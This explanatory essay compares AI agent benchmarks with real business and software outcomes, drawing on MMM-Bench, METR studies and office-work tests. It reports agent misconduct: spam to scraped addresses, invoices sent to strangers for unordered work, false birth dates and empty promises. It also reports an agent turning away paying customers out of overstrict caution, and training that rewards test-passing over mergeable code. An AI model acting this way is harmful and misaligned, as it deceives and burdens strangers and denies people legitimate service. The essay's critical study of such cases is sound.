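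Most of the agents' effort to find customers was spam. They sent 2,797 e-mails. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and wrote to them about a paid service for rewriting résumés. Qwen 3.8 offered to audit the code of public software projects, and when e-mail providers blocked its messages, it sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling \$12,350, for work they had not ordered. In its reasoning, it called the invoices "a legitimate sales action". After noticing the complaints, Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and voided the invoices.

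The recipients were real people, and neither the instruction nor the equipment suggested a game. The models may still have suspected a test, but their misconduct is harder to explain as play than the broken truces in Vending-Bench Arena. They may have been obeying an instruction that rewarded only money, or they may be disposed to act this way. The trial did not include a version with stricter instructions, which would have helped tell these explanations apart.

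### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs published a larger contest, Make Me a Million-Bench or MMM-Bench, on 5 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each had to invent and run five businesses, with \$1,000 for each. The businesses launched on 30 November and ran for 77 hours. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each had a bank account, a debit card, Stripe payments, web hosting, a browser and e-mail, and that the agents could start other agents to help. The rules banned cold outreach, which Qwen and Grok had relied on. The agents also had to deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy and sell something that a customer could not get by asking a chatbot.

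All 15 businesses lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the sales and loss of each one. The averages in the table are calculated from that list and match Faisal's. The revenue figures come from Faisal, and spending is revenue plus loss.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | \$0 | \$447 | \$89 | \$18 to \$254 |
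| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | \$698 | \$1,711 | \$203 | \$95 to \$503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | \$128 | \$1,410 | \$256 | \$130 to \$311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only \$65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it interpreted the 24-hour rule too strictly. The agents were supposed to manage without human help, but Astra asked for help 21 times. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf.

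Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales. Its business printing funeral programmes took in \$338 from two orders, more than any other business, but also had the largest loss, \$503. The model also sold energy reports, which builders need for permits, to four customers for \$316 in total.

Gemini 4 Neon completed tasks that the other models passed to a person. To do so, it twice entered a made-up birth date on a sign-up form, and it promised customers things it did not yet have. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to give a false birth date.

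With only five businesses per model, chance could explain part of the ranking. The 95 percent confidence interval, by Welch's method, for GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.2 is about −\$100 to \$325 per business. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Gemini 4 Neon is clearer, with an interval of about \$40 to \$290. There is no reliable difference between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon.

Andon Labs concludes that the models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. Claude Fable 5.2's advertising results give this some support. About 1.7 percent of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4 percent typically for businesses run by people. At 4 percent, the same clicks would have brought in about \$1,640, about \$70 less than the model spent, if the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil. But the published losses leave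 out the cost of running the models. If running them cost as much per business as in Bottleneck Labs' trial, that cost came to about \$6,000, more than twice the total published loss of \$2,742.

### What a simulated shop leaves out

Real trade asks for several things that a vending machine simulation supplies or omits.

| Feature | Vending-Bench 2 | Real businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | A program calculates sales, and some buyers ask for refunds | Customers bargain, joke and forge documents |
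| Product | Goods that suit a vending machine | In MMM-Bench, the agent has to invent something to sell |
| Advertising | The machine's location brings the customers | All 12 sales in MMM-Bench came through Google Ads |
| Identity | The agent starts with working accounts | Websites ask for a birth date or acceptance of their terms |
| Law | The agent can't lose a licence or face a fine | Onion contracts, wages and alcohol sales all have legal limits |
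| Time | The next day begins when the agent ends the current one | The agent waits for replies and deliveries |

Andon Labs added dishonest suppliers, supplier closures and refund requests to the second version of Vending-Bench because of its experience with real machines. Most of these additions concern suppliers, but the best-documented losses in the real shops came from customers. Claudius gave discounts to people who pleaded for them and sold metal cubes below cost because customers were enthusiastic about them. Buyers in Vending-Bench 2 can complain, but they can't spend an afternoon persuading the agent that a company rule forbids it to charge them. An agent that ignores every complaint does well in the simulation, but Vending-Bench 2 can't show whether it would have resisted Anthropic's staff better than Claudius did or driven them away. Designers could test for excessive generosity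 by having a language model play customers who ask for discounts and measuring how much the agent gives away.

A simulation can also fail to reveal what an agent believes is legal. If Claudius had agreed to the onion contract in a simulated market without laws, the program would have recorded a profit or a loss, and nobody would have learned that the deal was illegal.

An agent in a simulation can always move on to the next event, but one running a real business has to decide how long to wait and when to check for a reply. Almost every agent in Bottleneck Labs' trial spent most of the 72 hours asleep, and Meta's Muse slept for over 40 hours straight. Sleeping makes sense when an agent has advertised and is waiting for orders, but it wastes time when nobody has heard of the business. Vending-Bench would not test whether an agent can tell these situations apart.

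### Does MMM-Bench contradict Vending-Bench 2?

GPT-6 Astra, which topped the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard in September, turned \$500 into an average of about \$15,500 on that benchmark. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, lost money in all five of its real businesses. This does not refute the simulation, because almost everything else differed between the two cases, including the model version. Business results can fall from one version to the next, as they did with Claude Opus 4.8.

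The tasks also require different abilities. An agent on Vending-Bench 2 takes over a machine in a place where people already want drinks. In MMM-Bench, the agent needed an original idea, a website and strangers willing to pay for something new to them, so a person could manage a kiosk very well and still fail at it.

The real contest also lasted only three days, less than 1 percent of the simulated year. After three days on Vending-Bench 2, even the best agent would probably have less than its starting \$500, because it would have paid for stock that had not yet arrived or sold. The 50-day runs of CEO-Bench may have been too short for the same reason.

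The comparison is slightly closer for GPT-5.6 Sol, since a model of that name took part in both Vending-Bench 2 and Bottleneck Labs' trial. Andon Labs reports that it averaged \$9,619 over the simulated year in Vending-Bench 2. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, it earned nothing in 72 real hours, during which it sent 20 messages offering to improve companies' web pages and got no reply. The two tests still differ in task and duration.

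MMM-Bench is evidence against the broader claim that a high balance in Vending-Bench 2 shows a model can make money in business generally. Real vending machines are a better test of the narrower claim that a model can run a vending machine. According to technews, Andon Labs says that the leading models could run its machines at a profit by the end of 2025. But *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), on the Russian site ixbt.com, describes the projects on Pion, Andon Labs' platform for AI-run businesses, as still unprofitable, including the vending machines. Financial accounts for each machine, with the model used and the human help it received, would resolve this conflict.

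### How a real contest can mislead

MMM-Bench used real money, so its results don't depend on whether simulated losses would carry over to the real world, but its score can still be a poor measure of business ability. An agent that left all five accounts untouched would have had an average loss of zero and beaten every model. The idle agent on τ-bench's airline tasks exposed the same kind of fault.

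Suppose an agent spends $s$ dollars and each dollar brings in $r$ dollars of sales. Its profit is

$$(r-1)s.$$

When $r$ is below 1, the agent loses more the more it spends. Claude Fable 5.2 took in about 41 cents for each dollar it spent, while GPT-6.2 Astra took in nothing. GPT-6.2 Astra still ranked higher because it spent about a quarter as much, \$89 per business. If Claude Fable 5.2 had spent that amount and still taken in 41 cents per dollar, it would have lost about \$53 per business and come first.

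Spending little may have been sensible. Andon Labs says GPT-6.2 Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy", and an investor who sees no good opportunity should keep the money. The score is therefore reasonable evidence of financial restraint over three days, but poor evidence of the ability to find customers and sell to them. That ability matters more to someone who wants an agent to run a business or wants early warning that models can acquire money, so for them Claude Fable 5.2's 11 sales are more informative than GPT-6.2 Astra's first place.

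The short duration makes caution look better than it might over a longer period. A business pays for its website and first advertisements up front, while repeat orders and recommendations come later. With 77 hours to go, an agent has no reason to build a reputation. The season may also have affected the results, since the contest took place during the Christmas shopping period and one of the businesses was called Santa Picked Up.

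The contest also did not include people working under the same rules. Most human founders with \$1,000 and three days might also have lost money, and the 4 percent conversion rate for businesses run by people may come largely from firms that have had months to improve their advertising. Andon Labs could run the businesses for several months and report sales, spending and profit separately. It could compare these results with those of people who start with the same \$1,000, and with an account that holds \$1,000 and is left untouched.

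## Comparisons of benchmark scores with results at work

A contest like MMM-Bench produces one profit figure for each of a few businesses. Software projects provide much more evidence. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source program, and the programmers who maintain it decide whether to accept the change. An evaluator can show these maintainers code that an agent wrote for a benchmark and compare their decisions with the benchmark's results. Office work allows a similar comparison when professionals judge a finished report or spreadsheet.

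### Would the maintainers accept the code?

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, whose own programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's proposed changes to the code passed those programmers' tests 38 percent of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 of the changes and found none ready to accept into the projects.

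Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting faults, and one did not do what the task required. Patches that had failed the tests had faults in documentation and formatting about as often, so passing was a poor indicator of those qualities. But four patches are a small sample. If half of all passing patches were ready to merge, a sample of four would still have a 1 in 16 chance of containing none.

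METR (2026) followed this with a larger study, in which maintainers reviewed code without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. Four maintainers from three projects read 296 patches by five models, covering 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They also read 47 patches by people that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, so some of their rejections of the models' patches must also reflect inconsistent judgement.

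To allow for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, which turns a rate of 34 percent into 50. The adjustment is exact if maintainers reject about a third of good patches at random and never accept a bad one. The adjusted rate is too high if they sometimes accept bad patches, and too low if they recognised some of the human patches and judged them more leniently.

Scores from the automatic tests were on average 24 points higher than the maintainers' scores with the adjustment, and 35 points higher without it. Even on the adjusted figures, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

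Maintainers rejected patches that did not solve the problem, broke other code or ignored the project's standards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly by writing cleaner code, while GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models at this. A rejection for poor style is less serious than one for code that doesn't work, but both leave someone with more work to do.

The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would read the maintainer's comments and revise the patch. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. It also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. Tests from real projects can be too strict, however, because, as OpenAI explains, programmers write them to check one specific change. METR looked for overly strict tests on 27 tasks and found one case. With so small a sample, the true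 rate could plausibly be as high as 19 percent, but correcting for the rate METR found barely changed the results.

### Do AI tools save developers time?

In early 2025, when the best models could complete 40 to 52 percent of SWE-bench Verified on their own, METR ran a trial to find out whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 developers to list tasks in projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of 246 tasks, chance decided whether the developer could use AI. The researchers estimated

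$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1.$$

The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 39 percent. They had predicted that AI would save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39 percent, and experts in machine learning 38 percent.

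The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. It is still a useful example because good benchmark scores, expert forecasts and the developers' own impressions all suggested the opposite of the measured effect.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the ten developers who had been in the first trial (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and 4 percent less for the 47 newcomers (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because many of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most were not in the trial.

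Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five and make no difference to the rest. AI would save her 25 percent of her total time. If she holds back three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will measure a saving of only about 14 percent.

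Surveys avoid this problem but depend on participants' impressions. In a survey by METR (2026), participants reported a median threefold increase in speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. METR's staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, perhaps because they remembered how far the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed.

### Helping a person and working alone

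These trials measure how quickly a person finishes tasks with an AI tool available, while SWE-bench counts the tasks that an agent finishes alone.

Suppose a task takes a developer $T$ minutes by hand. Instructing an agent and checking its work takes $c$ minutes, and the agent succeeds with probability $p$. If it fails, the developer does the task by hand. The expected time is

$$c + (1-p)T,$$

so using the agent saves time only if $p$ is greater than $c/T$. With a 60-minute task, 20 minutes of checking and a 40 percent success rate, the average is 56 minutes, a small saving. If checking takes 30 minutes, the average is 66, and the same agent slows the developer down. A benchmark score supplies $p$ but not $c$.

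An agent that never finishes a task may still be useful. None of the 15 patches in METR's first comparison was ready to merge, but the reviewers estimated that a person could repair each one in 42 minutes on average, nearly half the time saved compared with the 78 minutes for the original work. The estimate is probably optimistic, because the reviewers had the finished human solution and did not count the time needed to instruct the agent. Both projects that the patches were written for had also taken part in the 2025 trial, in which AI made developers slower overall.

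Similarly, an agent that occasionally tries to buy 10,000 cans can still benefit a shop owner who approves every order, but it may bankrupt one who leaves it unsupervised while on holiday.

### From lines of code to releases

Saving time on a task may not lead to more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, then compared how their output changed. The table shows the estimated changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request asks others to review and merge changes.

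| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated |

Demirer and colleagues report a cumulative increase of 180 percent in commits and 30 percent in releases. Each figure is roughly the sum of its row, but only the figure for commits includes agents working alone. Without those agents, the increase in commits is about 145 percent, which is a fairer comparison but still far larger than the increase in releases.

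They explain it by human work that AI has not speeded up, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If human effort stays the same and the previous stage produces $x$ times as much, a simplified version with their fitted values gives an output of

$$y = \left(0.75\,x^{-3} + 0.25\right)^{-1/3}$$

times the original. Doubling the input raises output by 43 percent, and even an unlimited input raises it by only 59 percent. Several such stages in a row leave little of the original gain. The model fits the autocomplete column well, but the researchers call it highly stylised and chose its two parameters to match those same five later stages.

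The effect on releases may be smaller than the effect on commits partly because the two estimates cover different developers. The estimate for releases includes only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool. For Claude Code, it covers 2,800 developers, compared with 17,346 for commits. AI raised commits most among the least active developers, and people who publish releases are probably more active than average. But even among the most active quarter of developers, agents working alongside them raised commits by 62 percent, three times the overall effect on releases.

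The study is also observational, so developers may have adopted the tools just as they were becoming busier. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a popular tool without AI, and found a lasting 23 percent rise in commits. This suggests that busier periods explain only a small part of the effect on coding. A bias of that size would matter much more for the 20 percent increase in releases, but the bias may differ between stages.

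Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. Either way, a count of new apps would give a more favourable picture than a count of users.

### Context and judges in three benchmarks of office work

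GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and GDPx test agents on professional work and apply professional standards, instead of studying people at work. They differ in how much the agent has to find out and in who decides whether it has succeeded.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | GDPx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experienced professionals | Freelancers on the website Upwork | 14 firms that sell training data to AI companies |
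| What the agent receives | A request with the full context and any files | A client's brief and every necessary file | A simulated workplace that it has to search |
| Standard of success | Experts compare the result with a professional's, without knowing which is which | People judge whether a reasonable client would accept it | Pass or fail in some fields, partial credit in others |

OpenAI's GDPval covers the broadest range of work areas and skills among the 43 benchmarks that Wang and colleagues compared. When it launched in 2025, experts rated the best models' work at least as highly as the professional's on about half the tasks. BestHub's *GPT-5.5 Launches Overnight, Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Key Programming Benchmarks* gives later scores of 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5 and 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. These scores measure how often experts favour or accept a model's work in a comparison,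 not how much of a job the model can do.

The experts may also reward attractive formatting. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 beat the professional on 48 percent of PowerPoint tasks but only 14 percent of plain-text tasks. Formatting could explain the gap, but the PowerPoint tasks may also be easier for the model. Giving experts the same content in two formats would distinguish between these explanations.

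The projects in Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* are much longer. There are 240 of them, including designs, videos and 3D models, and they took freelancers an average of 28.9 hours. The index excludes projects that needed conversations with the client, so an agent never has to ask what the client wants. The main score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. Every project counts equally in this score, although prices varied widely, with an average of \$633 and a median of \$200. Scale AI therefore also reports the dollars earned.

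GDPx, released by the research firm SemiAnalysis on 2 November 2026, makes the agent find its own context. In one finance task that Under30CEO describes, the agent has to search about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12 percent, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9 and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

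Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* explains that the 12 percent is an average over eleven equally weighted fields and three attempts. Some fields give partial credit, so the figure is not exactly a share of completed tasks. One of the fields is alignment, so the score also mixes what agents can do with how they behave. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters held back both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Without the three fields where the filters intervened, Astra comes first. The full score is relevant to a security company that can't get past the filters, but not to estimates of the model's underlying ability.

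The models that lead GDPx are newer than the ones that scored above 80 percent on GDPval, so the difference in scores must come from the tests. Having to search for context is one likely reason, since GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when OpenAI shortened the prompts. But the GDPx tasks are also harder and are scored differently. Running the same GDPx tasks with the relevant files already selected would show how much of the difficulty comes from the search.

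Expert judgement is an imperfect criterion. According to Under30CEO, SemiAnalysis criticised GDPval because its human experts agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time on a selected subset of tasks. Such disagreement lowers any correlation with the experts' ratings, as the attenuation formula describes.

### Predictive validity and the choice between two models

A test has predictive validity if its scores predict an outcome measured later. For an employer's test, the outcome might be a supervisor's rating after a year. For AI models, it might be the share of patches that maintainers merge or the profit of a real shop, and the correlation between scores and outcomes is calculated across models instead of people. None of the studies above estimates that correlation well. METR's merge study comes closest, but it covers five models, four of them from Anthropic. With five independent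 models, even a correlation of 0.9 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.99.

Pooling results from several years would add models and probably raise the correlation, but it could mislead a buyer. In this invented example, each of four generations has two models.

| Generation | Model | Benchmark score | Success at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 18% | 8% |
| 1 | B | 22% | 12% |
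| 2 | C | 38% | 22% |
| 2 | D | 42% | 18% |
| 3 | E | 58% | 28% |
| 3 | F | 62% | 32% |
| 4 | G | 78% | 42% |
| 4 | H | 82% | 38% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.98. Within a generation, however, the model with the higher score is better at work in two cases and worse in the other two, so choosing by score is no better than choosing at random. The score reliably shows that G and H are better than A and B, but a buyer in the fourth generation is choosing between G and H, and H scores higher but is worse at work.

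In its merge study, METR estimated each model's time horizon twice. The first estimate counted a task as a success if the patch passed the tests, and the second counted it as a success if maintainers would merge the patch.

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
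| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first in both columns, but GPT-5 ranks above Claude Opus 4 on the tests and below it in the maintainers' judgments. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are of similar length. The reversal may therefore be chance, though it fits the maintainers' complaints about GPT-5's code quality.

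The invented example works because both columns rise with general improvement. Psychologists call a single influence that raises many different scores a general factor. To find out whether a benchmark adds anything beyond it, an investigator can calculate a partial correlation, which removes what the benchmark $X$ and work $Y$ both share with general ability $G$:

$$r_{XY\cdot G} = \frac{r_{XY} - r_{XG}\,r_{YG}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XG}^2)(1-r_{YG}^2)}}.$$

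Scores in a simulated shop could correlate 0.80 with profit in real shops and still add little to what a buyer could predict from an average of other benchmarks. If that average, used as a measure of general ability, correlates 0.90 with the simulation scores and 0.85 with real profit, the partial correlation between simulation scores and real profit, controlling for general ability, is only about 0.15.

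### Training and changing standards

A benchmark that predicts well at first may stop doing so once developers train for it. Much recent training uses tasks that a program can check. The model attempts each task many times, and training makes the behavior in the passing attempts more likely. If the program ignores documentation and code quality, that part of the training doesn't reward them.

Suppose 40 percent of a model's patches pass the tests and maintainers would merge half of those, or 20 percent of the total. After further training, 60 percent pass, but maintainers would merge only 35 percent of those, or 21 percent of the total. The benchmark score has risen by 20 points, while the share of patches that maintainers would merge has risen by one point. METR's researchers warned in 2025 that raising scores on automatically graded benchmarks might not bring matching gains in productivity.

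METR's later study gives this only weak support. The models' adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test scores (standard error 5.5), and most of that difference disappeared when METR included only the leading model at each date.

Keeping the tasks secret helps only partly. Scale AI calculates its leaderboard from 230 private projects and publishes just ten, which makes it harder to train on the answers, but a developer can still buy thousands of similar projects. The firms that wrote the GDPx tasks sell such material, so they have a commercial interest in showing that current models need more of it, though that alone does not make the tasks unfair.

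The criterion can also change over time. METR expects that, as agents write more open-source code, maintainers may change which patches they accept. The same patches from a model could then have different acceptance rates in different years. METR's second trial had a similar problem. Fewer developers were willing to work unaided, so the comparison with unaided work became harder to make.

Epoch AI avoided such a comparison by asking three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce the changes merged into OpenAI's Codex program. The models estimated that, on a small but growing share of days, one contributor's changes would have taken more than 24 hours. This method measures the output of a person and an agent together on one company's project, relies on AI models to judge that output, and can't show whether the changes were worth making.

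For a buyer who has to choose between two current models, a direct trial avoids the need for a correlation across generations. Chance would decide which model gets each real task, and someone who doesn't know which model did the work would judge it. Such a trial has to be fairly large. If maintainers would merge 40 percent of one model's patches and 50 percent of the other's, detecting the difference four times out of five takes about

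$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.5)}{(0.5-0.4)^2} \approx 385$$

tasks for each model. METR's maintainers covered 95. Giving both models the same tasks would reduce the number somewhat, because differences in difficulty would cancel out.
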